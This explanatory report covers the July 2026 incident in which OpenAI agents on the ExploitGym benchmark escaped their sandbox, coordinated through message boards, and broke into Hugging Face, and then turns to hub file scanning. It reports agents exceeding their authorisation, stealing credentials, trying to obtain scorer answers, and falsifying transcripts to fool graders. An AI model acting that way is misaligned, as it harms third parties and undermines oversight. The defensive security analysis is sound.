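# Securing model hubs and evaluation pipelines: separating benchmark artefacts from malicious activity

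## Model hubs, evaluation pipelines and the July 2026 intrusion

A model hub is a shared online service that stores and distributes machine-learning models, datasets and small applications. Hugging Face runs the best-known one, where anyone with an account can publish. It hosts more than a million models, according to the blog Hive Security. Some of the datasets on a hub are benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for measuring what a model can do. Developers run benchmarks through an evaluation pipeline, a chain of software that gives a model the tasks, runs its actions, and scores and records the results.

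Security benchmarks consist largely of programs with real flaws and inputs that trigger them, and some include complete attacks. These files, and the traces a test run leaves behind, are called benchmark artefacts. To a malware scanner or an engineer on call, they can look much like the work of an intruder. Malicious activity is unauthorised access, alteration or theft, whether or not anyone intended harm. The distinction depends on what the system's owner permitted and what the program or person then did.

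In July 2026, a benchmark run became malicious activity in this sense. OpenAI was testing AI agents on a security benchmark when the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

### What a hub does with an upload

To upload files, software presents an access token, a secret string that lets it act as a user or service. It then writes the files into a repository, which is roughly a folder with an owner and a version history. Hugging Face has repositories for models, datasets and "Spaces", which are small applications that it runs. An owner can make a repository public, private or gated, which means other users have to request access. A separate storage service holds the large files and releases private ones only to requests with a valid token.

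Automated checks then scan the files for malware and other known dangers. No editor reads a submission before it appears, so these checks provide most of the protection for people who download a stranger's files.

A model file can sit in a hub's storage unopened until a user downloads it, but the hub's own machines read and interpret a dataset soon after it arrives so that visitors can see its first rows and search it. A server process called a dataset worker opens the file to preview, convert or index it, following whatever format and layout instructions the uploader supplied. The agents entered Hugging Face by this route.

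The last step is serving the files. People download them through a browser, but much of the traffic comes from other software, including evaluation pipelines that fetch a benchmark or model by name. Evaluators rely on the hub to deliver the file that the publisher uploaded. Benchmark makers also keep private test material on hubs and trust that the models under test will not gain access to it.

### How an evaluation pipeline runs a security test

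The benchmark in the July case was ExploitGym (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which contains 898 tasks, each built on a real vulnerability in widely used software. Of these, 520 concern ordinary programs such as the media converter FFmpeg, 193 concern the Linux kernel, and 185 concern V8, the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers. University researchers designed the benchmark, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

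Each task gives the model the source code of a flawed program, the means to build and run it, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default the model does not see the patch that later fixed the flaw. Triggering the flaw usually only crashes the program, but the model has to produce a working exploit, one that runs code with privileges the model should not have.

A language model only produces text, so the pipeline wraps it in a harness. This software gives the model the task, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output and repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of time. A model running in such a loop is called an agent. Wang and colleagues mostly used the AI companies' own coding tools as harnesses and allowed two hours per task.

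The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep code from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 describes a research environment that gave each run its own container, a lightweight form of isolation in which the programs on a machine share one operating system. The containers for these tests had no direct connection to the internet, so they installed any extra software they needed from a package mirror, an internal copy of public software repositories. Many runs shared the same mirror and the same password for it.

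ExploitGym runs the flawed program in a container or virtual machine separate from the agent, under a user account with few rights. The agent may send the program input and ask for a reset when it breaks. Under this setup, the agent has permission to attack only one program on one machine through one known flaw.

To confirm that an exploit worked, the pipeline requires the agent to submit a flag, a secret string stored inside the target where the agent has no legitimate access. The scorer, the program or model that decides whether a solution passes, compares the submitted string with the correct one. In ExploitGym's published design, a correct flag is not enough to pass. A second AI agent acts as judge and reads the log of the whole run, including every command and its output, to see whether the first agent used the intended flaw or a shortcut, such as copying a known public exploit. Evaluators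 who adopt a benchmark may omit such checks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, reported their understanding that OpenAI had not implemented the judge's check in the July runs.

Among the models of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best under this procedure, solving 157 and 120 tasks respectively. Some of the remaining tasks may be impossible for any model, because some vulnerabilities cannot be turned into an exploit, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones. OpenAI reviewed many attempts by its models and found that none of them had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. If some of those are impossible, their zeros are scoring artefacts, which means they reflect a defect in the test rather than the ability it is meant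 to measure.

*CyberGym* (2025), whose name turns up throughout the incident, is an earlier benchmark related to ExploitGym. It covers 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The model gets the code and a written description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. An ExploitGym task begins at about that point, and Wang and colleagues drew most of ExploitGym's 520 tasks on ordinary programs from the CyberGym collection. A successor by Shi, Rheem and colleagues, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), runs from finding a flaw to patching it and covers 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects. Work with the original CyberGym also uncovered 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities, so a file left over from a benchmark run can be used to attack current software.

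Commercial models are trained to refuse many requests for attacks, and separate programs called classifiers watch for high-risk security activity and block it. Developers switch off some of these safeguards for tests like ExploitGym. A model that refuses to write an exploit fails the task, so its score measures how well the refusal works rather than what the model could do for someone who got round it. OpenAI said it ran ExploitGym without its production classifiers to estimate maximal capability, which it would use to design the safeguards for release. Wang and colleagues also ran their main experiments with safeguards disabled, under the companies' trusted-access programmes for security work.

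The reasoning is sound for measurement, but it makes safety depend entirely on controls outside the model. In July the agents also lacked the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its commercial products and the automatic review of risky actions, so the only remaining safeguards were the sandbox and whoever was monitoring it.

### From a package mirror to Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report traces the problem back to 20 April 2026, when agents first wrote a file of their own to the package mirror, Artifactory, from which they were supposed only to fetch software. On 12 May, an agent in a training run lacked a file that its task required and left a note in the mirror asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the mirror as a message board. On 26 May, agents used the mirror to reach the internet.

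These early episodes came from training runs unconnected to ExploitGym, but by late June the same behaviour had appeared in the security tests. Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the mirror on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and on-call staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the mirror failed under the load. OpenAI took it offline, replaced it with a rebuilt one, reported the flaw to the vendor and resumed its security evaluations on 7 July.

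A day later, agents had found further weaknesses in the mirror, regained internet access and set up a new message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 1,200 of them used the board and that about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had built for internal use and trained for persistence. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, contributed less.

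On 9 July the agents took over a CyberGym application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as their base outside OpenAI. On 10 July they found working access tokens belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Early on Saturday 11 July, a dataset they had uploaded caused a Hugging Face dataset worker to disclose credentials, and that afternoon they ran their first commands on a worker. In under 13 hours they went from one worker to administrator-level access in several clusters, the groups of servers that run Hugging Face's services. They spent the rest of the weekend collecting credentials, benchmark files and source code.

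Hugging Face published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary, which reports about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Activity was uneven, according to the daily figures that noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* took from the reconstruction: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th.

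The total of 17,600 covers only the actions that investigators could recover, and some of those took place outside Hugging Face, on the machine at Modal. This is why more than a quarter of them fall on the first two days, before the agents had got anything out of a Hugging Face server. Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs from the Modal machine while it was fighting off the intrusion and matched them with its own records. Some of the agents' attack code was still publicly accessible two months later. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September by a group of outside researchers, rests on more than 80,000 pieces of this code that the group reassembled from public web links. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings and described it as duplicates of material it already had.

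### Two investigations of one incident

For several days, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that the problem it was looking at involved the other. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents and said that the company did not know which model had driven it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

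On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about agents that were by then seizing control of parts of its research infrastructure. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, because its intruder had used the same credentials. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which follows a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as when OpenAI understood that there had been a single incident. According to OpenAI's report, the address of OpenAI's package mirror and an outside storage account the agents had used also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, which supported the link.

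OpenAI (2026) made the attribution public on 21 July, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. Hugging Face published its technical timeline on 27 July, Wijk and colleagues published their report on 26 August, and OpenAI published its technical report in August too. The accounts are not fully independent. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction, and Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises from transcripts that OpenAI supplied. However, Wijk and colleagues took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

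### What the agents reached

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed the content of five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest that they relate to the challenges and solutions of ExploitGym and CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about search queries to the dataset server. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' recorded reasoning, concluded that most of the agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked. Either aim would explain why agents with such wide access took so little from other customers.

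The damage to internal systems was much wider. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production dataset workers and gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and staff messaging system, and downloaded four private repositories. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines.

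The notice of 16 July reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and said that Hugging Face had verified its container images and published packages as clean. The summary of 27 July went further on the hub's contents, stating that no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected apart from the five datasets.

These findings are narrower than they may sound. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not show that the intruder was unable to make one. OpenAI's report supports this. On 13 July the agents modified a private source repository at Hugging Face and opened a draft change to the code, which triggered an automated build. The draft was never merged or released, and it never reached the production systems. The agents also wrote to the public side of the hub,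 where they uploaded datasets and used public dataset repositories to pass on commands and stolen data. Hugging Face's statement that public content was unaffected must therefore refer to what its users had published, not to everything on the hub at the time.

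## Why benchmark files and test runs resemble attacks

The agents also left files on Hugging Face's own servers, and the staff who cleaned up could not always tell which ones were dangerous. The main account of this problem is the *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association, released on 27 July. It draws on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's response team and on a call that nearly 700 heads of corporate security attended, according to the alliance's press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

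Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, wrote for the training organisation SANS that Hugging Face had rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because scattered benchmark code was "indistinguishable from real rootkits". A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's files and programs, usually by altering the operating system. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* describes the code as harmless material from a capture-the-flag benchmark, a security test in which the player has to obtain a flag.

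Neither account describes the files, but the resemblance could come from ExploitGym's tasks, many of which involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A successful solution to one of these tasks takes control of the kernel. Many rootkits work at the same level, so an engineer who opens either kind of file may find code that interferes with the same parts of the system. The agents had also installed real remote-control software on Hugging Face's dataset workers, so responders had no reason to assume that a suspicious file was only left over from a test.

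These reports all derive from the post-mortem and the people who wrote it, but their claims differ in strength. iTnews reported that the code "closely resembled" rootkits, while a list of Lee's conclusions in The Stack said it "looked exactly like" them. Lee's summary is also imprecise in places. According to it, Hugging Face said that no user data was taken, but Hugging Face's own timeline lists five customer datasets whose content the agents accessed. The reports are good evidence that the responders had difficulty telling the files apart during the emergency, but they do not establish that a specialist with more time would have failed to do so.

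### Files made for a test and files left by a run

Benchmark makers produce some suspicious files on purpose. These include vulnerable targets, which are programs with a known flaw, packaged so that a model can attack them, and proof-of-concept exploits, which are code or input that demonstrates the flaw. Benchmarks for malware detectors contain real malware, because a detector's score on imitations would be a poor measure of how well it detects real malware. Researchers also publish deliberately backdoored models, which behave normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input, so that others can test methods for finding backdoors.

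An exploit or a malware sample endangers whoever it is used against, while a vulnerable target mainly endangers the person who runs it, especially on a machine that strangers can reach. Software that runs a benchmark carries the same risk as a vulnerable target. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the CyberGym application the agents used as their outside base let anyone on the internet run code inside its sandboxes.

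Other artefacts appear only when a model takes the test. During the July runs, more than 70,000 messages and files passed through the agents' main message board between 8 and 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and shut down six model-created pods (small groups of containers). *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, catalogued 547 objects in two public repositories where the agents had stored material. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of them, including the source code of dozens of tools, command output and stolen files.

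One of these leftovers imitated a file made for a test. From 9 July, agents worked to place their own container image (the packaged file from which a container starts) in OpenAI's package mirror under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. They did this so that their assigned target would start from their image, which would have let them complete the task. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any workload had run the false image.

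What a run leaves behind can also serve as a foothold, meaning anything that lets an intruder return. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier runs had left in a readable part of the mirror, and used it to regain administrator rights without having to repeat the original break-in.

Defenders can prepare more fully for published benchmark files than for what agents create themselves. A benchmark maker can list the files it publishes with a digest of each one (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), and a hub can then recognise exact copies wherever they appear. Nobody can list in advance the notes, accounts and tools that agents will improvise.

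### Five kinds of evidence

Investigators can examine the content, behaviour, origin and effect of a file or an action, and whether anyone authorised it. The table below compares this evidence for an agent doing its assigned task, the same kind of agent inside Hugging Face, and an ordinary piece of malware. The malware example comes from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), which describes two language models with a remote-control program attached to the end of the file.

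| Evidence | Agent attacking its assigned program | Agent inside Hugging Face | Model with hidden malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A working exploit | Working exploits | A language model with a program attached |
| Behaviour | Breaks into a program and takes a secret | Breaks into servers and takes secrets | Produces replies meant to start the attached program |
| Origin | A benchmark run | A benchmark run | A hub account with no known link to a test |
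| Authorisation | The evaluator permits it | Hugging Face did not permit it | Users did not agree to it |
| Effect | Control of a disposable test machine | Loss of credentials, code and private data | Remote access to the user's computer |

The first two cases are nearly the same in content, behaviour and origin. They differ in authorisation and effect.

**Content** is what a scanner or an analyst can read in a file without running it. A benchmark exploit is useful only if it works on real software, so it will also work for a thief. The evaluator and the thief may hold identical files, which no inspection can tell apart. OpenAI found that its commercial safeguards would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. That would have been a fair description of the text, even though the test had asked for those answers.

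Hugging Face's responders gave the attack data to leading commercial models and asked for help reconstructing the intrusion, but the models refused. The Cloud Security Alliance explains in its advice on the incident that a classifier trained to spot malicious content cannot distinguish a responder studying an exploit from an attacker building one. The responders finished the work with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that they could run on their own machines.

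Harmful uploads can also have unremarkable content. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes three further models that contain no malware themselves but instruct AI coding agents to download and run a script. It also describes a case that the software company JFrog investigated, in which an account uploaded a "model" that contained no model weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it.

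**Behaviour** covers what a program does when it runs, or what an account does over time. It reveals more than content does, but usually only when several actions are viewed in sequence. Installing a package, looking up a credential and sending a request to an outside server are each routine, and the Cloud Security Alliance advises defenders to watch for the combination. According to Lee, the early reconnaissance at Hugging Face produced signals that were each too weak for staff to escalate.

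The intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded, mixed skilled moves with malformed commands, and filled logs with incoherent text, iTnews reports. This pattern eventually persuaded the defenders that they were dealing with autonomous agents. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July also suggested that the system was built on a harness for security research. This evidence could not establish whether a criminal or an evaluator was running the harness, since both can use the same tools.

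Agents can also manipulate records of their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, hoping to fool the scorer. OpenAI reported that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

**Origin** means who made a file or started a process, and why. It is the evidence most likely to clear a genuine benchmark artefact, but it can also reassure people too much. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alarm about a port sweep (a check for network services a program might be able to reach) to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. They had also seen agents using the package mirror as a way into the wider network. The staff identified the source correctly, but that did not establish whether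 the test permitted the agents to do any of this.

Attackers also run tests. In the JFrog case, an AI agent published a fake model that stole credentials, and the malware ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload. The stolen data it sent back to Hugging Face included the agent's own API key and database password. JFrog found no sign that any real victim's data had come back. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day.

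**Authorisation** has to come from the owner of the affected system. OpenAI could permit its agents to attack an ExploitGym target because it ran both the agents and the target, but it could not authorise an attack on Hugging Face. Its own report describes the agents as acting "offensively without authorization". Many of the agents had evidence that they lacked authorisation. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

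A working password or token is weak evidence that its user has permission. The Hugging Face tokens that the agents found worked, but their owners had exposed them by accident. The agents' first message board, built in May, is harder to classify because they used a mirror password that OpenAI had issued to them. They had permission to enter and did not need to exploit any flaw, but what they did there exceeded that permission. Defenders who look only for exploits would miss this kind of misuse.

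Hugging Face has since added a note for AI agents to the file that lists its contact address for security researchers. In it, Hugging Face tells any agent instructed to find vulnerabilities there that CyberGym is publicly available on GitHub and that there is "no need to hack us". The note is partly a joke and cannot stop an agent that ignores it, but it would make it harder for an evaluator to argue later that the limits were unclear.

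**Effect** is what an action changed, disclosed or destroyed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI similarly calls the models' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. A lack of malicious intent may matter for blame and for preventing a repeat, but Hugging Face had to replace the same credentials regardless of intent.

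A test run that breaks into a third party is both a benchmark artefact and malicious activity, since it began as a test and caused a real intrusion. An investigator who has established the origin or the effect still has to establish the other. Hugging Face, for example, reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

### What a scanner's warning is worth

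A hub must judge most uploads before they have had any effect, often from little more than their content. How far it can trust a scanner's warning depends on both the scanner and how common each type of file is.

The following example uses invented numbers. A hub receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 100 are malicious, 1,000 are benchmark artefacts and 998,900 are ordinary. Its scanner flags 95% of the malicious files, 80% of the benchmark artefacts and 0.1% of the ordinary files. Published measurements of real scanners vary widely, so these rates only illustrate the arithmetic. The hub then checks provenance, which is verifiable evidence of who made a file, from what, and whether it has changed since. The last column shows what remains after the hub uses this evidence to clear 90% of the flagged benchmark artefacts.

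| Type of upload | Uploads | Share flagged | Flags | Flags after clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95% | 95 | 95 |
| Benchmark artefact | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 80 |
| Ordinary | 998,900 | 0.1% | 999 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 1,894 | 1,174 |
| Malicious share of flags | | | 5.0% | 8.1% |

Before clearance, 95 of 1,894 flags, or about 5%, point to a malicious file. Clearing 720 benchmark artefacts saves reviewers 38% of their work but raises the malicious share only to about 8%, because most of the remaining flags are false alarms about ordinary files. Even clearing every benchmark artefact would raise the share only to 8.7%. Clearing 90% of the artefacts and also cutting the false alarm rate for ordinary files from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 35%.

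The same numbers give a precise form to the weakness of content as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two flagging rates:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (share of malicious files flagged ÷ share of the other type flagged)

When the alternative is an ordinary file, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.001, or 950. The odds that the file is malicious rise from about 1:10,000 to about 1:10, so the flag is very informative. When the alternative is a benchmark artefact, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, and the odds rise only from 1:10 to about 1:8.4. The flag does little to distinguish malicious files from benchmark artefacts because the scanner reacts to features that both share.

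Real base rates are uncertain and can change quickly. The five poisoned models in ThreatRoundup's first report came from malspark's scan of 3.27 million public model repositories. That is about 1.5 per million, though such a scan detects only the tricks it is designed to detect. At the other extreme, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces promoting fake game cheats. If 3,500 of the ordinary files in the hypothetical million were malicious instead, and the scanner caught them at the same rate, about two-thirds of all flags would be correct. However, a file scanner might well miss such Spaces because the malware they advertise may be stored elsewhere.

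### If attackers can obtain the same clearance

The calculation assumes that no malicious file passes the provenance check. Suppose attackers can get clearance as easily as benchmark makers can, so that the hub also clears 90% of the flagged malicious files. Only nine or ten of the original 95 would remain in the review queue, among nearly 1,100 flags, and the malicious share would fall below 1%. The queue would be shorter than before, but the hub would release about 85 malicious files that its scanner had caught.

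Clearance can do harm well before that point. If attackers obtained clearance for 40% of their flagged files, the malicious share would return to 5%, the same as with no clearance, and the hub would catch 57 malicious files instead of 95.

A file's description is weak evidence that the file is safe to clear, because anyone can put the word "benchmark" in it. A familiar name is little better, as the substituted CyberGym image showed. Trusted accounts can also be misused, since the agents held tokens that let them write to the hub as real users. A match with a digest that the benchmark maker published through a separate channel is harder to fake, because a modified file would not match. But a match shows only that the file is a genuine copy. A genuine ExploitGym exploit can still damage an unpatched computer, so a hub could reasonably store it with a warning but refuse to run it on its own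 servers.

### Why the odds differ on a compromised machine

Malicious files are more common than one in 10,000 on a server that an intruder has already controlled. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that investigators find 1,000 unfamiliar files on such a server, of which 100 are the intruder's tools, 300 are benchmark artefacts and 600 are ordinary files. The same scanner flags 95 of the tools, 240 of the benchmark artefacts and about one ordinary file, so 28% of the flagged files are malicious. Clearing 90% of the flagged benchmark artefacts raises this share to 79%.

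Unflagged files on the compromised server also deserve less trust. About one in 130 is malicious, compared with about one in 200,000 unflagged uploads on the hub. The real risk could be higher, because a rootkit may hide files from any scanner that runs on the same operating system.

Identifying a file as part of a published benchmark is also less reassuring on a production server than on the hub, where it plausibly explains why the file is there. Nobody at Hugging Face had asked for benchmark exploits on its production servers, and in July the intruder was itself a benchmark run. A genuine, unmodified exploit could have been a harmless leftover or one of the tools the agents were using. Removing a harmless file lost responders some time, but leaving a single foothold in place could have let the intruder back in. Replacing a doubtful system was therefore easier to justify than arguing over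 each file.

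## Scanning and signing the files on a hub

Hugging Face has to judge files as strangers upload them. The hub held 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). How dangerous a model file is depends first on its format, because files in some formats can run code when a program opens them.

### Why loading a model can run code

A trained model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine its output. To share a model, a developer saves it to a file, and the user's software rebuilds the model in memory from that file. Many developers use pickle, Python's own format for storing objects and the default for the machine-learning framework PyTorch.

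A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that Python carries out one by one to rebuild an object. Most of them only supply a number or a piece of text, but one kind fetches a named function from the software on the user's computer, and another calls that function with inputs from the file. Developers need both kinds to rebuild complicated objects. An attacker can use them to fetch and call a function that runs system commands, so the attack happens while the file is loading, before the user runs the model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that security researchers have warned about this since 2011.

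Hugging Face released an alternative called safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and details such as their names and dimensions. The format has no instruction for fetching or calling a function, so a program that reads the file has nothing to execute. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the reading program, but Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure and cite independent audits of it.

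A safetensors file may still come with other files that contain runnable code. A model with an unusual design needs Python code that tells the computer how to combine the weights, and the publisher often puts this code in the same repository. Hugging Face's software runs it only if the user switches on an option called "trust remote code". *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that this option lets the repository run any Python code on the user's machine, but that without it every user would have to rebuild the model's design by hand. Some other formats allow code inside the model itself. The Keras framework, for example, has a type of layer that can hold arbitrary Python.

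Pickle remains common, although newer repositories use it much less. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025. Repositories that offered only pickle accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar popularity threshold, but only to repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023 (9.3%).

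The 9% figure leaves out older repositories that people still use heavily, so the two figures do not show a fall from 45% to 9%. They do suggest that most new publishers have moved to other formats. The exceptions include large organisations. Qin and colleagues found recent pickle files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, including one downloaded 7.2 million times a month.

### What Hugging Face checks

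Each upload to Hugging Face starts several automatic scans. The first uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, to look for known malware in every file. Cisco provides an updated ClamAV engine for public files. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says that ClamAV does not cover attacks written as pickle instructions, so a second program, PickleScan, checks for those.

PickleScan reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the functions the file would import. The hub displays this list next to the file and highlights suspicious entries. Hugging Face maintains the lists of safe and unsafe functions on a best-effort basis and warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof".

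Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, scan the hub's models but disagree about what deserves a warning. Protect AI flags any model that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code is for, because attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless. JFrog analyses the code to try to establish whether it is malicious. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that, by 1 April 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Given Protect AI's rule, these figures count models with risky features and give little indication of how many were attacks.

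Another scan protects the uploader. A program called TruffleHog searches new and changed files for passwords, access tokens and other secrets on every upload, and Hugging Face emails the owner when it verifies one. The email does not disable the secret, and the tokens that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset in July still worked.

When a scan finds a dangerous file, Hugging Face places a notice on the repository and advises the owner to remove the file. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that in most cases Hugging Face leaves the model online and lets users download it at their own risk. The notice helps only people who look at the page. Protect AI found in an early survey that software downloading a flagged model or dataset received no warning. An evaluation pipeline that fetches files by name would therefore have downloaded flagged files without warning.

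A file can also lack a scan result. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that scans can take a few minutes and that a missing badge may mean the scan has not finished or has failed. Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues identified, 685 (7%) had no valid result from the hub's pickle scan.

### How often scanners are wrong

Two studies from autumn 2026 compared the main scanners. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) used the PickleBall researchers' collection of 252 benign and 84 malicious files. Qin and colleagues used 959 benign and 92 malicious files, including the PickleBall collection. In the table below, "missed" is the share of malicious files a tool passed as safe or failed to detect, and "false alarms" is the share of benign files it flagged.

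| Tool | How it decides | Missed (Ali and Case) | False alarms (Ali and Case) | Missed (Qin and colleagues) | False alarms (Qin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Lists of safe and dangerous functions | 6% | 6% | 0% | 28.7% |
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 11% | 6% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| Fickling | Short list of permitted functions | 98% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | Rules for dangerous functions and known flaws | 2% | 36% | not tested | not tested |
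| DITTO | A language model judges how the file uses each function | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0.7% |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches what it does | 44% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

Qin and colleagues developed DITTO, Ali and Case developed ModelShield, and each tool got the best results in its own team's study. Qin and colleagues calculated each tool's error rates only on the files it could read. ModelScan could not read about a fifth of their files, so its users would have had no answer for those.

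PickleScan's false alarm rate is 6% in one study and 28.7% in the other. The extra benign files in the larger collection explain only part of this gap, so the two teams probably counted different outputs of the tool as alarms. A scanner's published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the test files and the rule for counting alarms.

Most false alarms occur because a scanner that works from a list flags functions by name, and harmless and harmful files can use the same function. A typical example is a general-purpose Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Rebuilding many image-recognition models requires it, but an attacker can also use it to reach a dangerous command. The hub had labelled 21 of the popular pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found them benign. Most were image-recognition models of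 this kind.

JFrog had earlier examined all the models that Hugging Face marked unsafe because of pickle scanning and reported that more than 96% were false positives. JFrog was promoting its own scanner as the remedy, but the later result from Qin and colleagues also suggests that false positives are common. JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models labelled "suspicious", including a legitimate model with 3 million downloads a month, and argued that users learn to ignore a label they see so often.

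Scanners also miss attacks. Attackers can replace a listed function with an unlisted one that does the same job, or package the file so that the machine-learning framework can open it but the scanner cannot. They can also misuse a framework's legitimate features. Ali and Case tested 29 published variants of these methods, and none of the four existing scanners caught them all. JFrog describes a different kind of miss, in which loading a model that the hub had marked safe downloaded a second, malicious model.

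ModelShield caught all 29 variants because disguising a file does not change what it does when it runs. ModelShield loads each model in a monitored environment, records its requests to the operating system, and matches them against patterns of harmful behaviour. This takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.5 seconds or less for the four scanners that only read files. One copy can check about 4,900 models a day. ModelShield can miss code that waits for a particular input or date, and because it runs on Linux, it does not detect attacks written for Windows.

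DITTO traces what the pickle instructions would do without running the file, then gives a language model the relevant steps to judge. The result depends heavily on the model used. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no errors. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the judge. This failed in the one case that Qin and colleagues describe, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

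### Restricting what a pickle file can do

Users can also load pickle files with software that blocks calls to any function outside an approved list. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6. The approach does not depend on recognising an attack, but it also blocks legitimate models that need other functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would block. Some libraries turn the protection off so that their own models will load.

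Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which creates a separate list for each library by analysing which functions the library's own models need. It blocked all 84 malicious files in their collection, loaded 79.8% of the benign ones, and added about 2.6% to loading time. Failing to load one benign model in five may be acceptable to a company that uses a few models, but an evaluator who has to test whatever developers submit would need another way to handle the rest, such as loading them in a sandbox.

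### How many flagged models are real attacks

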